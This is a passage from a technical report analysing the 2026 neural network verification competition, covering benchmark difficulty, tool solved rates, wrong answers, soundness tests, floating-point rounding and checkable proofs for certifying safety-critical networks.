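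| Collins RUL CNN | 2–16 (robustness properties) | 60,000–262,000 | 348 s | 100% | 73% | 7 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 39% | 2 |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 111 s | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| ml4acopf | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 600 s | 99% | 90% | 0 |
| MalBeWare | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | 101 s | 100% | 81% | 1 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | 209 s | 99% | 93% | 0 |
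| YOLO | up to 8,112 | – | 300 s | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Traffic signs recognition | 2,700–12,288 | 905,000–1.8 million | 480 s | 80% | 0% | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 3,600 s | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | – | – | 101 s | 100% | 92% | 1 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | – | – | 101 s | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Adaptive cruise control | – | – | 101 s | 100% | 68% | 1 |
| Smart Turn multimodal | – | – | 101 s | 100% | 0% | 2 |

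The solved rates are nearly uniform, but the share of instances proven ranges from 0 to 100%. In six of the 18 benchmarks, fewer than half the instances ended in a proof, and in four of those six, none did. The last column shows that on eight benchmarks at most one tool solved every instance, which matters to an engineer who wants a second tool to confirm the first tool's results.

For each benchmark in the table with 30 or fewer varying inputs, at least one tool solved every instance. The 17 instances that α,β-CROWN left open come from the power-grid, MetaRoom, YOLO and traffic-sign benchmarks. However, a small number of varying inputs doesn't guarantee that a tool will solve every instance. In the research benchmark cGAN, only five inputs vary, and the best tools still left one of its 21 instances open. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters.

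### What makes a verifier run out of time

Network size is a poor predictor of timeouts. This is clearer in the research benchmarks than in the application benchmarks, because the best tools still fail on many of the research instances. These results are again from α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Parameters | Average time limit | Proven | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
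| VGGNet16 | one pixel to 150,528 values | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging certified training | 3,072 or more | – | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| ViT | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG16, a classifier for large photographs, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark are about 1,900 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved. Only ACT reported more proofs on ViT, claiming all 200, but that result needs checking.

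Some VGG16 properties let only one pixel change, which makes the verification problem far smaller than the network. VGG16's first layer applies filters of 3 by 3 pixels to an image of 224 by 224. Changing one pixel can affect the layer's output at only nine of the 50,176 positions, so the verifier can treat the rest as constant. The affected patch grows in later layers, but many of the neurons it reaches have a state that is already fixed. Other properties let all 150,528 input values change. The proposer does not say by how much, and a small enough change would still leave the state of most neurons fixed. The tools also had 20 minutes per instance.

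Transformers are difficult to verify because their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the image, then apply softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. As with the products in the power-grid benchmark, a verifier has to enclose these curved functions between straight lines, and splitting them narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Training matters as much as architecture. Konstantin Kaulen built the certified-training benchmark from six networks trained to be easy for verifiers to bound. Giraud and colleagues took the same general approach with power grids. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for the four networks that classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. The "wide" networks have the same seven layers but more neurons.

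| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Classified correctly | Proven robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

There were far fewer timeouts at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255, even though the larger radius allows changes four times as large. Kaulen trained each network for its own radius, and training for 8/255 restricts a network so strongly that its bounds stay tight. It also lowers accuracy from about 84% to 57%. Widening the networks more than doubled the timeouts at the smaller radius and made no difference at the larger one.

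Because of the timeouts, the results also cannot show which network is more robust at 2/255. The standard network is robust on at least 66.0% of the images, and on 72.6% if the property holds for every image that timed out. For the wide network the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. A developer choosing between the two would have to prefer the one that is easier to verify, which may not be the more robust one.

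The number of neurons that remain unstable explains most of these results better than parameter count does. That number depends on how far the inputs can move and how the developers trained the network, so parameter count alone doesn't determine it. Brix and colleagues reached a similar view of the remaining difficulties after the 2022 competition. They listed fairly small networks with little regularisation (training that keeps weights small or bounds tight), medium-sized image classifiers that need many splits, very large networks in which all inputs vary, and tasks other than classification, among others. VGG16 and YOLO suggest progress on the last two, though YOLO's proposers shrank the network first.

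### How proposers set the difficulty

A benchmark's proposer decides how much the inputs may vary and how long the tools may run, and changing either can make a hard benchmark easy. The CORA team's benchmark has 180 instances with an average time limit of 30 seconds. The team chose short limits, arguing that a proof that takes days is hard to justify in safety-critical work. The best tools solved 84% of the instances. They might find more proofs with an hour per instance, so the unsolved instances show only what the tools could not do quickly.

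Under the six-hour rule, a benchmark with more instances must give each one less time. In TLL Verify Bench, a script picks as many networks as fit, so a longer time limit per instance means fewer networks. LinearizeNN, at 15.0 hours, and ml4acopf, at 11.5, exceed the six hours. The extra time probably mattered little for LinearizeNN, where the tools needed far less than their limits in the instances discussed above. For ml4acopf, enforcing the rule would have cut the average limit per instance from 600 seconds to 313, which might have kept the slower tools from finishing some proofs.

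Proposers also remove instances. For the ViT benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team discarded every image for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample, and every image that simple bound propagation could already prove. In a hypothetical case, a network classifies 1,000 images correctly. The attack finds counterexamples for 200 of them, simple bounds prove 600 robust, and 200 are left. The proposer submits 100 of these, and the best tool proves 61, so the reported solved rate is 61%. On all 1,000 images, the same tool would settle about 922 (92%) and prove robustness for about 72%.

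The certified-training benchmark has real figures for the same effect. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 test images, so it settled 95%. About 23,000 of the images were easy because the networks misclassify them, which makes the original image a counterexample. It settled about 92% of the rest. Kaulen then sorted the properties by running time and drew ten per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 instances, or 63%. The shorter average time limit contributed to the drop, but the earlier timeouts also made up 30% of the sample, compared with only 5% of the full set.

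The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet proposers also removed the easy proofs, but kept some images with known counterexamples (about 18% for CIFAR-100) to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. The solved rates on these benchmarks therefore combine a few easy refutations with proofs that all need more than basic bounds.

Filtering of this kind makes a benchmark look harder than ordinary use, while simplifying the networks makes it look easier. The ViT team reduced the number of layers and attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside the network by a mean and a spread that depend on the image, so a verifier has to bound a division. Batch normalisation uses constants after training, which makes it linear. The two transformers classify only about 60% of test images correctly, so a developer would be unlikely to deploy them.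 Two other application benchmarks, the single large index network in NN4Sys and the shrunken YOLO, have the same weakness.

Many of the people who make these choices also write verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the thirty benchmarks, alone or with partners, and those seven contain 1,006 of the 3,618 instances. Four other groups with tools in the 2026 competition proposed six more. The α,β-CROWN team's own tool left 77 instances unsolved on ViT and 40 on CIFAR-100, so this overlap has not simply produced easy wins. It is likelier to bias the kinds of network included, because a team tends to propose networks that its program can at least read, which leaves networks with unusual operations for someone else to propose.

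### Votes, tuning and tools out of the box

Tool teams also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track. A team has an incentive to vote for problems that its program supports, and the outcome is consistent with this, since at most five of the thirteen tools gave correct answers on any one of the six extended benchmarks. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic sign benchmark won enough votes for the regular track even though only three tools succeeded on it. Voting removed no benchmarks in 2026, because each received at least one vote. It did affect the headline totals of proofs and counterexamples per tool, which cover only the regular track.

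Tuning probably has a larger effect. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition program separately from its main version and asks people to use the competition program only to reproduce the results. NNV's developers likewise choose the method to suit each benchmark. An engineer who downloads a tool's recommended version is therefore not running quite the same program and settings that produced the solved rates.

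*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight exact verifiers without tuning their default settings. The test covered 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, 41 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images per classifier and up to an hour per query. The table gives the number of instances that the three verifiers for graphics cards solved on ReLU networks when each pixel could change by up to 0.012 of the brightness range.

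| Verifier | Digits, of 2,500 | Small colour images, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of the three | 2,308 | 2,364 |

α,β-CROWN had won the competition in 2021 and 2022, but on the colour images it solved 504 fewer instances than BaDNB, a verifier whose framework had come third in 2021. The two tools also reversed places on the digits. Someone who picked a tool from the competition ranking would have done badly on one of the two sets.

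Most of that gap comes from counterexamples. Of the 2,364 colour-image instances that at least one tool solved, 2,262 were refuted and only 102 were proved, so BaDNB's lead over α,β-CROWN must include at least 402 counterexamples. A better search for them might have closed much of the gap, and search settings are something competition teams adjust. A solved rate can also be high when few networks' properties are proved robust, since BaDNB solved 93% of the instances but the tools together proved only 4% of the properties.

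Some failures were unrelated to difficulty. Neurify, one of five verifiers that run on ordinary processors, solved 871 of the digit instances. Most of those it missed involve networks that take images in a three-dimensional format, which it cannot read. It solved 915 colour-image instances, the most of the five, including 119 that none of the other four solved. No colour-image instance was solved by all five.

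König measures this complementarity by removing one tool at a time and counting the instances that no other tool solves. Splitting the same total time between two tools can solve more instances than giving it all to one. Neurify and VeriNet with half an hour each solved 963 of the colour-image instances, compared with 915 for Neurify alone with the full hour. The gain is modest, and it might differ on better hardware, since the study restricted these verifiers to one processor core and 3 GB of memory.

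The tools in this study date from around the 2021 and 2022 competitions, and α,β-CROWN has added several techniques since then. Its lead on the 2026 application benchmarks also means that other tools can add less to its results. But those benchmarks have been public for years, and the study's warning is about networks that nobody has tuned for. A similar test of the 2026 versions would be more useful to an engineer than another year of rankings.

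### How the mix of benchmarks changed

The first competition, in 2020, had five benchmarks. Only ACAS Xu came from an application, and the other four used standard image sets. Eight teams took part on their own computers, and only one attempted every benchmark. In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark, which led to one on database indexes. From 2022, teams could submit or endorse up to two benchmarks, and companies could propose problems without entering a tool. Collins Aerospace's maintenance predictor was added that year, very likely by this route.

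The competition had 12 scored benchmarks in 2022. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it had 25 in 2025, 16 of them in the regular track, and it reached 30 in 2026, with 24 in the regular track. The largest network grew from 856,000 parameters in 2020 to 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022. The 2022 network, VGG16, was still the largest in 2026. Since 2022, the benchmarks have instead become more varied, adding problems from power grids, controllers, malware and sentence classification.

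Some applications in the 2022 edition are also missing from the 2026 list. These include reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to control something by trial and error, and image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The segmentation benchmark is probably the Carvana U-Net that only α,β-CROWN could handle in 2023. Certificate checks such as cersyve partly fill the gap left by reinforcement learning, but no 2026 benchmark is described as segmentation, which a self-driving car might use to find the edge of the road. An engineer who looked only at the 2026 tables would not learn that the competition had once included segmentation.

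A benchmark can return after an absence. ACAS Xu does not appear among the benchmarks that Brix and colleagues describe for 2022, but its current version is labeled 2023.

Sixteen of the thirty benchmarks in 2026 are labelled 2022, 2023 or 2024. Eight are labelled 2026, and four of those come from applications: the two ACAS Xu variants, adaptive cruise control and Smart Turn. All four are in the extended track and have no published description, which makes their results harder to interpret than those of the older application benchmarks.

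Because of these changes, solved rates from different years cannot be compared directly. The organisers kept a 2020 benchmark in the next two editions, unscored, to track progress, but it soon had too few unsolved instances to show further improvement. Brix and colleagues also advise proposers to avoid tasks that no tool can solve or that every tool can. This is sensible for a contest, but if proposers follow the advice, solved rates will stay away from 0 and 100% however much the tools improve, and the benchmarks will leave out the problems that no tool can solve.

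### A minimal tool and a deliberately harder network

SuperSimple makes it possible to tell whether a high solved rate reflects strong tools or easy instances. Kaulen entered it partly for this purpose and partly to show what a non-expert could achieve with modest computing power. He argues that a benchmark has little value for measuring further progress if a search for counterexamples and one round of bound propagation solve nearly all its instances.

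| Benchmark | Solved by SuperSimple | Its proofs, against the best tool's |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 99% | 120 of 121 |
| CORA | 82% | 21 of 25 |
| safeNLP | 76% | 161 of 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 49% | 54 of 139 |
| ml4acopf | 25% | 17 of 62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17% | 0 of 127 |
| NN4Sys | 13% | 26 of 194 |
| YOLO | 11% | 8 of 66 |

By this measure the malware benchmark is already solved, and its 100% solved rate doesn't show what branching can do. The power-flow and NN4Sys rates depend on techniques that SuperSimple lacks. SafeNLP lies in between, because SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but fewer than half of the proofs. The resulting 76% solved rate would mislead someone who needs guarantees.

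Filtering affects this measure too. SuperSimple proved no CIFAR-100 instances because the proposers had removed the images that bounds of this kind can prove. A low figure may also reflect missing support rather than difficulty. SuperSimple has no result on the Collins maintenance predictor, but α,β-CROWN needed about a second per proof there, so a software problem is a likelier explanation than hard instances.

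Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many existing benchmarks no longer evaluate modern verifiers well, because their instances are often too easy or too hard and their architectures too similar. Their program, ReluSplitter, takes the network and property from an old instance and turns stable neurons into unstable ones. The new network has the same outputs, but the property is harder to prove.

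A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron receives a number z that always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on and simply outputs z, so it costs the verifier nothing. But for any z,

z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

Each of the two new neurons receives a number between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. Feeding the sum into the original ReLU keeps the network's output the same for every input, including those where z is negative. But the verifier now has to enclose two bent functions between straight lines. With (z − 1)/2 as the upper line for the first neuron and 0 as the lower limit for the second, it can prove only that the sum is at most (z + 3)/2. At z = 1 this bound is 2, although the true value is 1. Over hundreds of neurons, such errors can force a verifier to branch where it previously did not need to.

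The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances, taken from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks. Some use the original networks, and those with altered networks get three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. NeuralSAT, which Nguyen's group develops, solved 108, and SuperSimple solved 52. The instances therefore separate the weaker tools but not the two leaders, the same fault Li and Nguyen found with older benchmarks.

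ReluSplitter also shows that two networks can behave identically and still take very different amounts of time to verify. A timeout may therefore come from how the network is written, and a developer may be able to rewrite the network, for example by merging neurons that are always on, before giving up on a proof.

### Whether a solved rate measures readiness

The solved rates are arguably a rough measure of readiness. They come from independent runs on comparable machines, which makes them far more trustworthy than the figures in a paper introducing a new method, whose authors may choose both the problems and the competing methods. But they cover only the benchmark instances, and an engineer's own instances may be quite different.

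The solved rates may be pessimistic, because proposers remove easy instances and set limits of a minute or two, whereas an engineer who certifies a network once could wait overnight. The certified-training figures support this, with 95% settled over all images and 63% in the benchmark. However, extra time helps less than one might hope, because each further level of splitting can double the work. After 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN still had no answer for one image in seven on the wide network. The argument also applies more to the research benchmarks than to the application benchmarks, where the tools already solve almost everything and the doubt is whether the properties are strong enough.

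The main objection is that a proposer can produce almost any solved rate by changing the size of the region. In the traffic sign benchmark, for example, run times suggest that the nine open instances are the ones with the smallest change. If so, α,β-CROWN solved all 36 instances with larger changes and none of those nine, and the benchmark's 80% depends on how many sizes the proposers included.

Reporting the largest provable change for each image would largely answer this objection, because an engineer could compare that number with the noise of a real sensor. MetaRoom's proposers could report it for each camera view, but the competition's format has one fixed question per instance and doesn't require it.

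Another objection is that the solved rate counts a refutation as a success, which suits a team looking for faults but not one that needs a guarantee. Smart Turn, for example, has a solved rate of 100% but no proofs. Reporting the proven, refuted and open shares separately would fix this, and the result tables already contain the numbers.

The solved rates exclude problems that never became benchmarks, an objection that has no good answer. A company cannot submit its problem in the required format if its network uses unsupported operations or its requirement concerns a whole flight. A company may also be unwilling to publish its network. Adding more instances of the present kind would not correct for these omissions.

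An engineer can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring a solved rate on the network in question. The engineer would write the properties the application needs, choose 100 operating conditions at random, and run two tools with default settings. If the tools settle 95 of the 100, the rate for all such conditions probably lies between about 89% and 98%. The competition cannot provide such a range for a product, because its instances are not a random sample of the conditions the product will meet.

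## Whether the reported verdicts are correct

A solved rate means little if some of the answers are wrong. In the regular track of 2026, Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 wrong answers, 955 of them from one tool, Agate.

### How the organisers check an answer

A tool that reports a property as violated must submit an input that breaks it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. If the tool reports that the property holds, it submits only the word "unsat". For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept "unsat" unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports "unsat" therefore loses 150 points if another tool finds a counterexample and gains 10 if none does.

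Agreement between tools is some evidence that a verdict is correct, but the tools are not fully independent. SuperSimple uses the bound-propagation library from the α,β-CROWN team, so a mistake in that library could lead both SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN to produce the same false proof.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
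| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, MalBeWare 2, ACAS Xu 1, Cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and N2v have no wrong answers.

The organisers' tables put false proofs and failed counterexamples in the same column, but other tools' results sometimes show which kind of error occurred. α,β-CROWN's one error was on an instance that no other tool answered. Under the rules, a proof counts as an error only if another tool's counterexample contradicts it, so this error must have been a counterexample that failed the check. ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu were on properties that several other tools proved, so they must also be failed counterexamples.

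Agate's developer blames its wrong answers on a last-minute bug, since fixed, in the code that writes out counterexamples. The counts are consistent with this. On the Collins maintenance predictor, for instance, 17 properties are false and Agate gave 17 wrong answers, so it probably recognised the false properties but submitted the wrong inputs as counterexamples. A user would notice this kind of error by running the network once on the submitted input, but could not detect a false proof that way.

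### ACT's 200 transformer proofs

ACT reported that all 200 properties in the vision-transformer benchmark (ViT) hold. α,β-CROWN came next with 123 proofs, then Vibecheck with 111. No tool refuted any of the properties.

The benchmark was very unlikely to expose a false claim, because its proposers had removed nearly every image for which an attack found a counterexample. A program that printed "unsat" for every instance would have received the same 2,000 points. The proposers warn in their description that this version may not reveal soundness problems.

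ACT's other results give some reason for doubt. On every other benchmark, it proved no more properties than α,β-CROWN. It proved 35 against 127 on CIFAR-100, and 139 against 418 on safeNLP. Its result on Dist Shift, the benchmark of sheared digits, is more worrying. Of the 72 properties in that benchmark, 64 are true and eight are false. ACT was right about all 64 true ones and refuted one of the false ones, but gave a wrong answer on the other seven. It would get this result if it had reported 71 of the 72 properties as proven, or if it had found seven counterexamples and submitted them incorrectly, as it apparently did on ACAS Xu.

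The 200 answers may still be right. The attack that filtered the images was thorough, so most of the remaining properties could well be true. ACT's developers also say that the tool runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within its computed bounds, which can catch some errors in the bounds. But correct answers would not show that the method is sound, and an engineer who applied ACT to another transformer would be relying on the method.

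One could test ACT further by increasing the allowed change per pixel on the same two transformers from 1/255 until an attack succeeds on many images, then running ACT on those images. Any proof it claimed would be false. The competition ranking doesn't depend on the outcome, since ACT would stay tenth in the regular track even without its 100 points for this benchmark.

### Answers from a search

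SobolBox got 100 points on LinearizeNN, although its developer calls its "unsat" answers unsound. It estimates the highest and lowest outputs by testing evenly spread sample points, then optimising near the most promising ones. If the true outputs range from 0 to 10 and the search finds 0.2 to 9.7, SobolBox will wrongly report that the output never exceeds 9.8. Bound propagation overestimates the range instead. It might return −1 to 12, which is too wide to prove the property but cannot lead to a false proof.

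In practice the search does well when few inputs vary. SobolBox gave 204 "unsat" answers in the regular track that nobody contradicted, 115 of them on ACAS Xu. Both of its errors were on cGAN, the image-generation benchmark, for properties that other tools refuted. It either declared these properties true or submitted counterexamples that failed.

A developer looking for early warning could reasonably use such a tool, but the competition gives the tool's answers the same 10 points as a proof. A similar question arises with NNV, because one of its methods gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The result tables do not show which of NNV's 1,028 proofs, if any, come from that method.

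### NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP

On the sentence-classification benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 1,049 answers and 86 were wrong, about one in twelve. The penalties outweighed its 963 correct answers, so it scored 0. If it had given no answer on those 86 instances and on the eight it got wrong in SoundnessBench, it would have finished third overall, ahead of PyRAT, instead of fourth.

False proofs are one possible cause. Another is a stricter check of counterexamples in 2026, which requires the submitted input to lie exactly within the allowed region. A counterexample often lies on the edge of that region, where rounding can push it out. If the upper limit for an input is 0.1234567 and a tool writes 0.123457, the input is too large by 0.0000003 and the counterexample fails the check.

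NeuralSAT came second in 2025, and its developers list the same version of their code for 2025 and 2026, so the change of rules is a plausible explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the tool might have come second in 2025 even with one bad benchmark. The organisers publish the raw result files, which should show whether NeuralSAT answered "sat" or "unsat" on these instances. An engineer should check them before using or rejecting the tool, because a rounding error in the output file is a much smaller defect than a false proof.

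### When a counterexample holds on only one machine

Computers store most network values with about seven significant digits and round after every operation. Two machines may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. As a result, some inputs in the 2025 competition were valid counterexamples on one machine but broke no property on another (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). The organisers therefore computed the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small one. Kaulen and colleagues report that the two rankings differed only in the order of NNV and nnenum, which swapped fifth and sixth place.

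Earlier editions allowed a tolerance on all the constraints, including the limits on the inputs. This means two contradictory answers can both count as correct. Suppose a network returns its input x, which may vary from 0 to 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.00005. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.0001 counts as allowed, and its output breaks the property.

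For 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and specified the software for checking counterexamples, down to the version of ONNX Runtime, the program that runs the network. They still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, but a counterexample that needs it cannot overturn another tool's proof, which probably explains why no team lost points over the dispute in the adaptive cruise control benchmark. The check still uses rounded arithmetic and runs on the processor of the machine that each team chose. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such details may change how borderline counterexamples are classified.

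### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks contain problems built to have known answers. The first, SAT ReLU by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks.

Each input stands for a logical variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", which fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A single neuron, ReLU(c − a − b), outputs 1 in this case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The network must also reject values between 0 and 1, for example by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property is then false exactly when the formula has a solution.

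α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right. CORA made one mistake and SuperSimple made 14.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. It follows *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues. A proposer can plant such a counterexample by choosing an input, then training the network to fail on it and to withstand attacks everywhere else.

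A hidden counterexample can lie in a narrow dip in the network's output. For example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 might have a margin of 1 everywhere except where both inputs lie in a band 0.002 wide, where it falls to −1. The output is flat outside the dip, so a gradient-based attack has no slope to follow. A random starting point has a 4 in a million chance of landing in the dip, so an attack with 1,000 starts has a 0.4% chance of success. A sound verifier may run out of time on this network but cannot prove the property, while one with a faulty bound might miss the dip and report a proof.

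The 2026 benchmark has 60 instances on two networks.

| Tool | Proven | Refuted | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

The counterexamples are evidently well hidden from ordinary attacks, because SuperSimple's search found none of the 45. CORA also found none, but it made no false claims, which is what an engineer wants from a verifier that cannot decide. At least five of NeuralSAT's eight errors are on instances where α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. If these errors are false proofs, the benchmark exposed the fault it was designed to expose.

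However, the two networks use only common operations, such as convolutions and ReLUs. The benchmark doesn't test attention layers, sines or sign functions, where the tools' code is newer and probably less mature. Zhou and colleagues discuss soundness tests with vision transformers, which would be a natural next step for ACT.

### A verifier that an AI wrote

Vibecheck came second in both tracks and gave no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software made by instructing an AI, often without reading all of the code. Bak published an account of the process in July 2026. Stony Brook's older tool, nnenum, made 58 errors.

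Vibecheck combines bound propagation, branch and bound and an exact optimiser, all of which could easily contain mistakes. Its record over both tracks is 1,316 refutations, which the organisers checked, and 2,024 proofs, which nobody contradicted. The strength of this evidence for the proofs depends on how many chances there were to catch a false one.

The competition gave fewer chances to catch a false proof than the totals suggest. Most tools look for a counterexample first and stop if they find one, so a false property tests the proving part of the program only when that search fails. Across the malware, traffic-sign and SoundnessBench problems, there are at least 22 instances where α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample and Vibecheck did not. Vibecheck did not claim a proof on any of them. That is encouraging, but with only 22 cases, its true error rate on such instances could still be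 as high as about one in eight.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to α,β-CROWN. No tool found more counterexamples than it did on any benchmark except TinyImageNet and adaptive cruise control, where one or two tools found one more. There are therefore very few independent tests of its proofs, because another tool can refute one only by finding a counterexample that α,β-CROWN's own search missed. Unlike Vibecheck, however, α,β-CROWN has been used by other researchers for years.

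People also write faulty verifiers, so AI authorship alone isn't a reason to reject a verifier's proof. But AI authorship does make it harder to justify trust by pointing to careful development. A coding agent could also check its verifier against the published results of earlier competitions, which would remove false proofs on the old benchmarks but wouldn't guarantee correct verdicts on a new network.

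An engineer can test the proving part of any tool by switching off its counterexample search and giving it a false property to prove. For example, if the maintenance predictor estimates 100 hours for a recorded window, the tool should not be able to prove that the estimate stays below 99 hours for that window and all inputs near it.

### From the network file to the device

Even a sound verifier usually proves a statement about an ideal network that computes without rounding, but the device that runs the network in an aircraft or car does round.

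Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact answer is 1. The usual 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217, so a processor that adds from left to right rounds the first sum to 16,777,216 and ends with 0. A processor that adds the two large numbers first gets 1.

A careful verifier rounds its lower limits down and its upper limits up, so that its own rounding can't invalidate the bounds. This doesn't always cover rounding on the device that runs the network. Suppose the network adds 1, a very large number and the negative of that number. If the verifier adds the two large numbers first, every step is exact and it correctly concludes that the answer is 1. A device that adds from left to right gets 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first step.

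Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and rounding errors are usually tiny, but the guaranteed limits on these errors can be much larger. For a sum of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the standard worst-case limit is about 0.06. An engineer could require a margin larger than the error limit for the whole network, but that makes the proof harder.

PyRAT's developers claim that the tool remains sound despite rounding errors, but in 2026 they limited this claim to ordinary processors. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics card in that year's competition, so the claim may not apply to all of its results. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit format reduces rounding errors but does not remove them.

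Converting a network for a small device can change it much more. If the developer stores weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits each, rounding can move a weight by about 0.004. In a neuron with 1,000 inputs of size 1, these changes could add up to about 4. The developer would then have to verify the converted network or prove that its outputs always stay close to the original's. The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark seems to contain queries of the second kind.

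The verifier also doesn't check the software around the network. If that software scales sensor readings differently from the training software, the network may receive inputs that the proof doesn't cover.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could give evidence for a proof, as it does for a refutation, by writing down the steps of its argument for a much simpler program to check.

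The small network from the first section gives an example. Its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Call the two neurons' outputs y₁ and y₂. A counterexample would have to satisfy all three of these conditions:

- y₁ + y₂ > 1.5
- y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
- y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the second and third gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts the first. The verifier only has to record which inequalities it combined and what it multiplied each one by (here, 1). The checker confirms that each line lies above its ReLU, then does the addition. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

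If the verifier splits the problem, it must supply such an argument for each piece, and the checker must also confirm that the pieces cover the whole region. These proofs can be large, since a million pieces with 300 factors of 8 bytes each take 2.4 GB. The checker doesn't have to search for good splits or factors, so a fault in the verifier's search cannot make the checker accept a false proof, though it can keep the verifier from finding a valid one.

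Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on proof production, one by NeuralSAT's developers. The organisers say that requiring proofs for "unsat" answers is a longer-term goal. They will also consider using the known answers of benchmarks such as SAT ReLU as the reference.

### What an assurance file would need

Under the airborne software standard DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool that replaces a required check, which means showing that the tool is reliable enough for the task, unless someone verifies the tool's output. Qualification would be difficult for a large research program that changes every year, whether people or an AI wrote it. With checkable proofs, the company could concentrate on qualifying the small proof checker and use any verifier, including Vibecheck, to find the proofs.

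Until then, an engineer could combine weaker evidence. For the maintenance predictor, the file could contain the exact network and properties, the verifier's version and settings, and the results of a second verifier that uses a different method and separate code. It could also report how both verifiers did on deliberately false properties of the same network. A second verifier is easy to find for this benchmark, because seven tools solved all 62 instances. It is harder to find one for the power-flow networks, where α,β-CROWN has 62 proofs and Vibecheck has 60, but the next tool has only 45.

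Others must also be able to repeat the runs. The organisers have made this easier by publishing the evaluation platform, and most teams list the exact version of their code. Repeating a run can reveal a copying error or an unstable result, but a faulty program will give the same false proof again.

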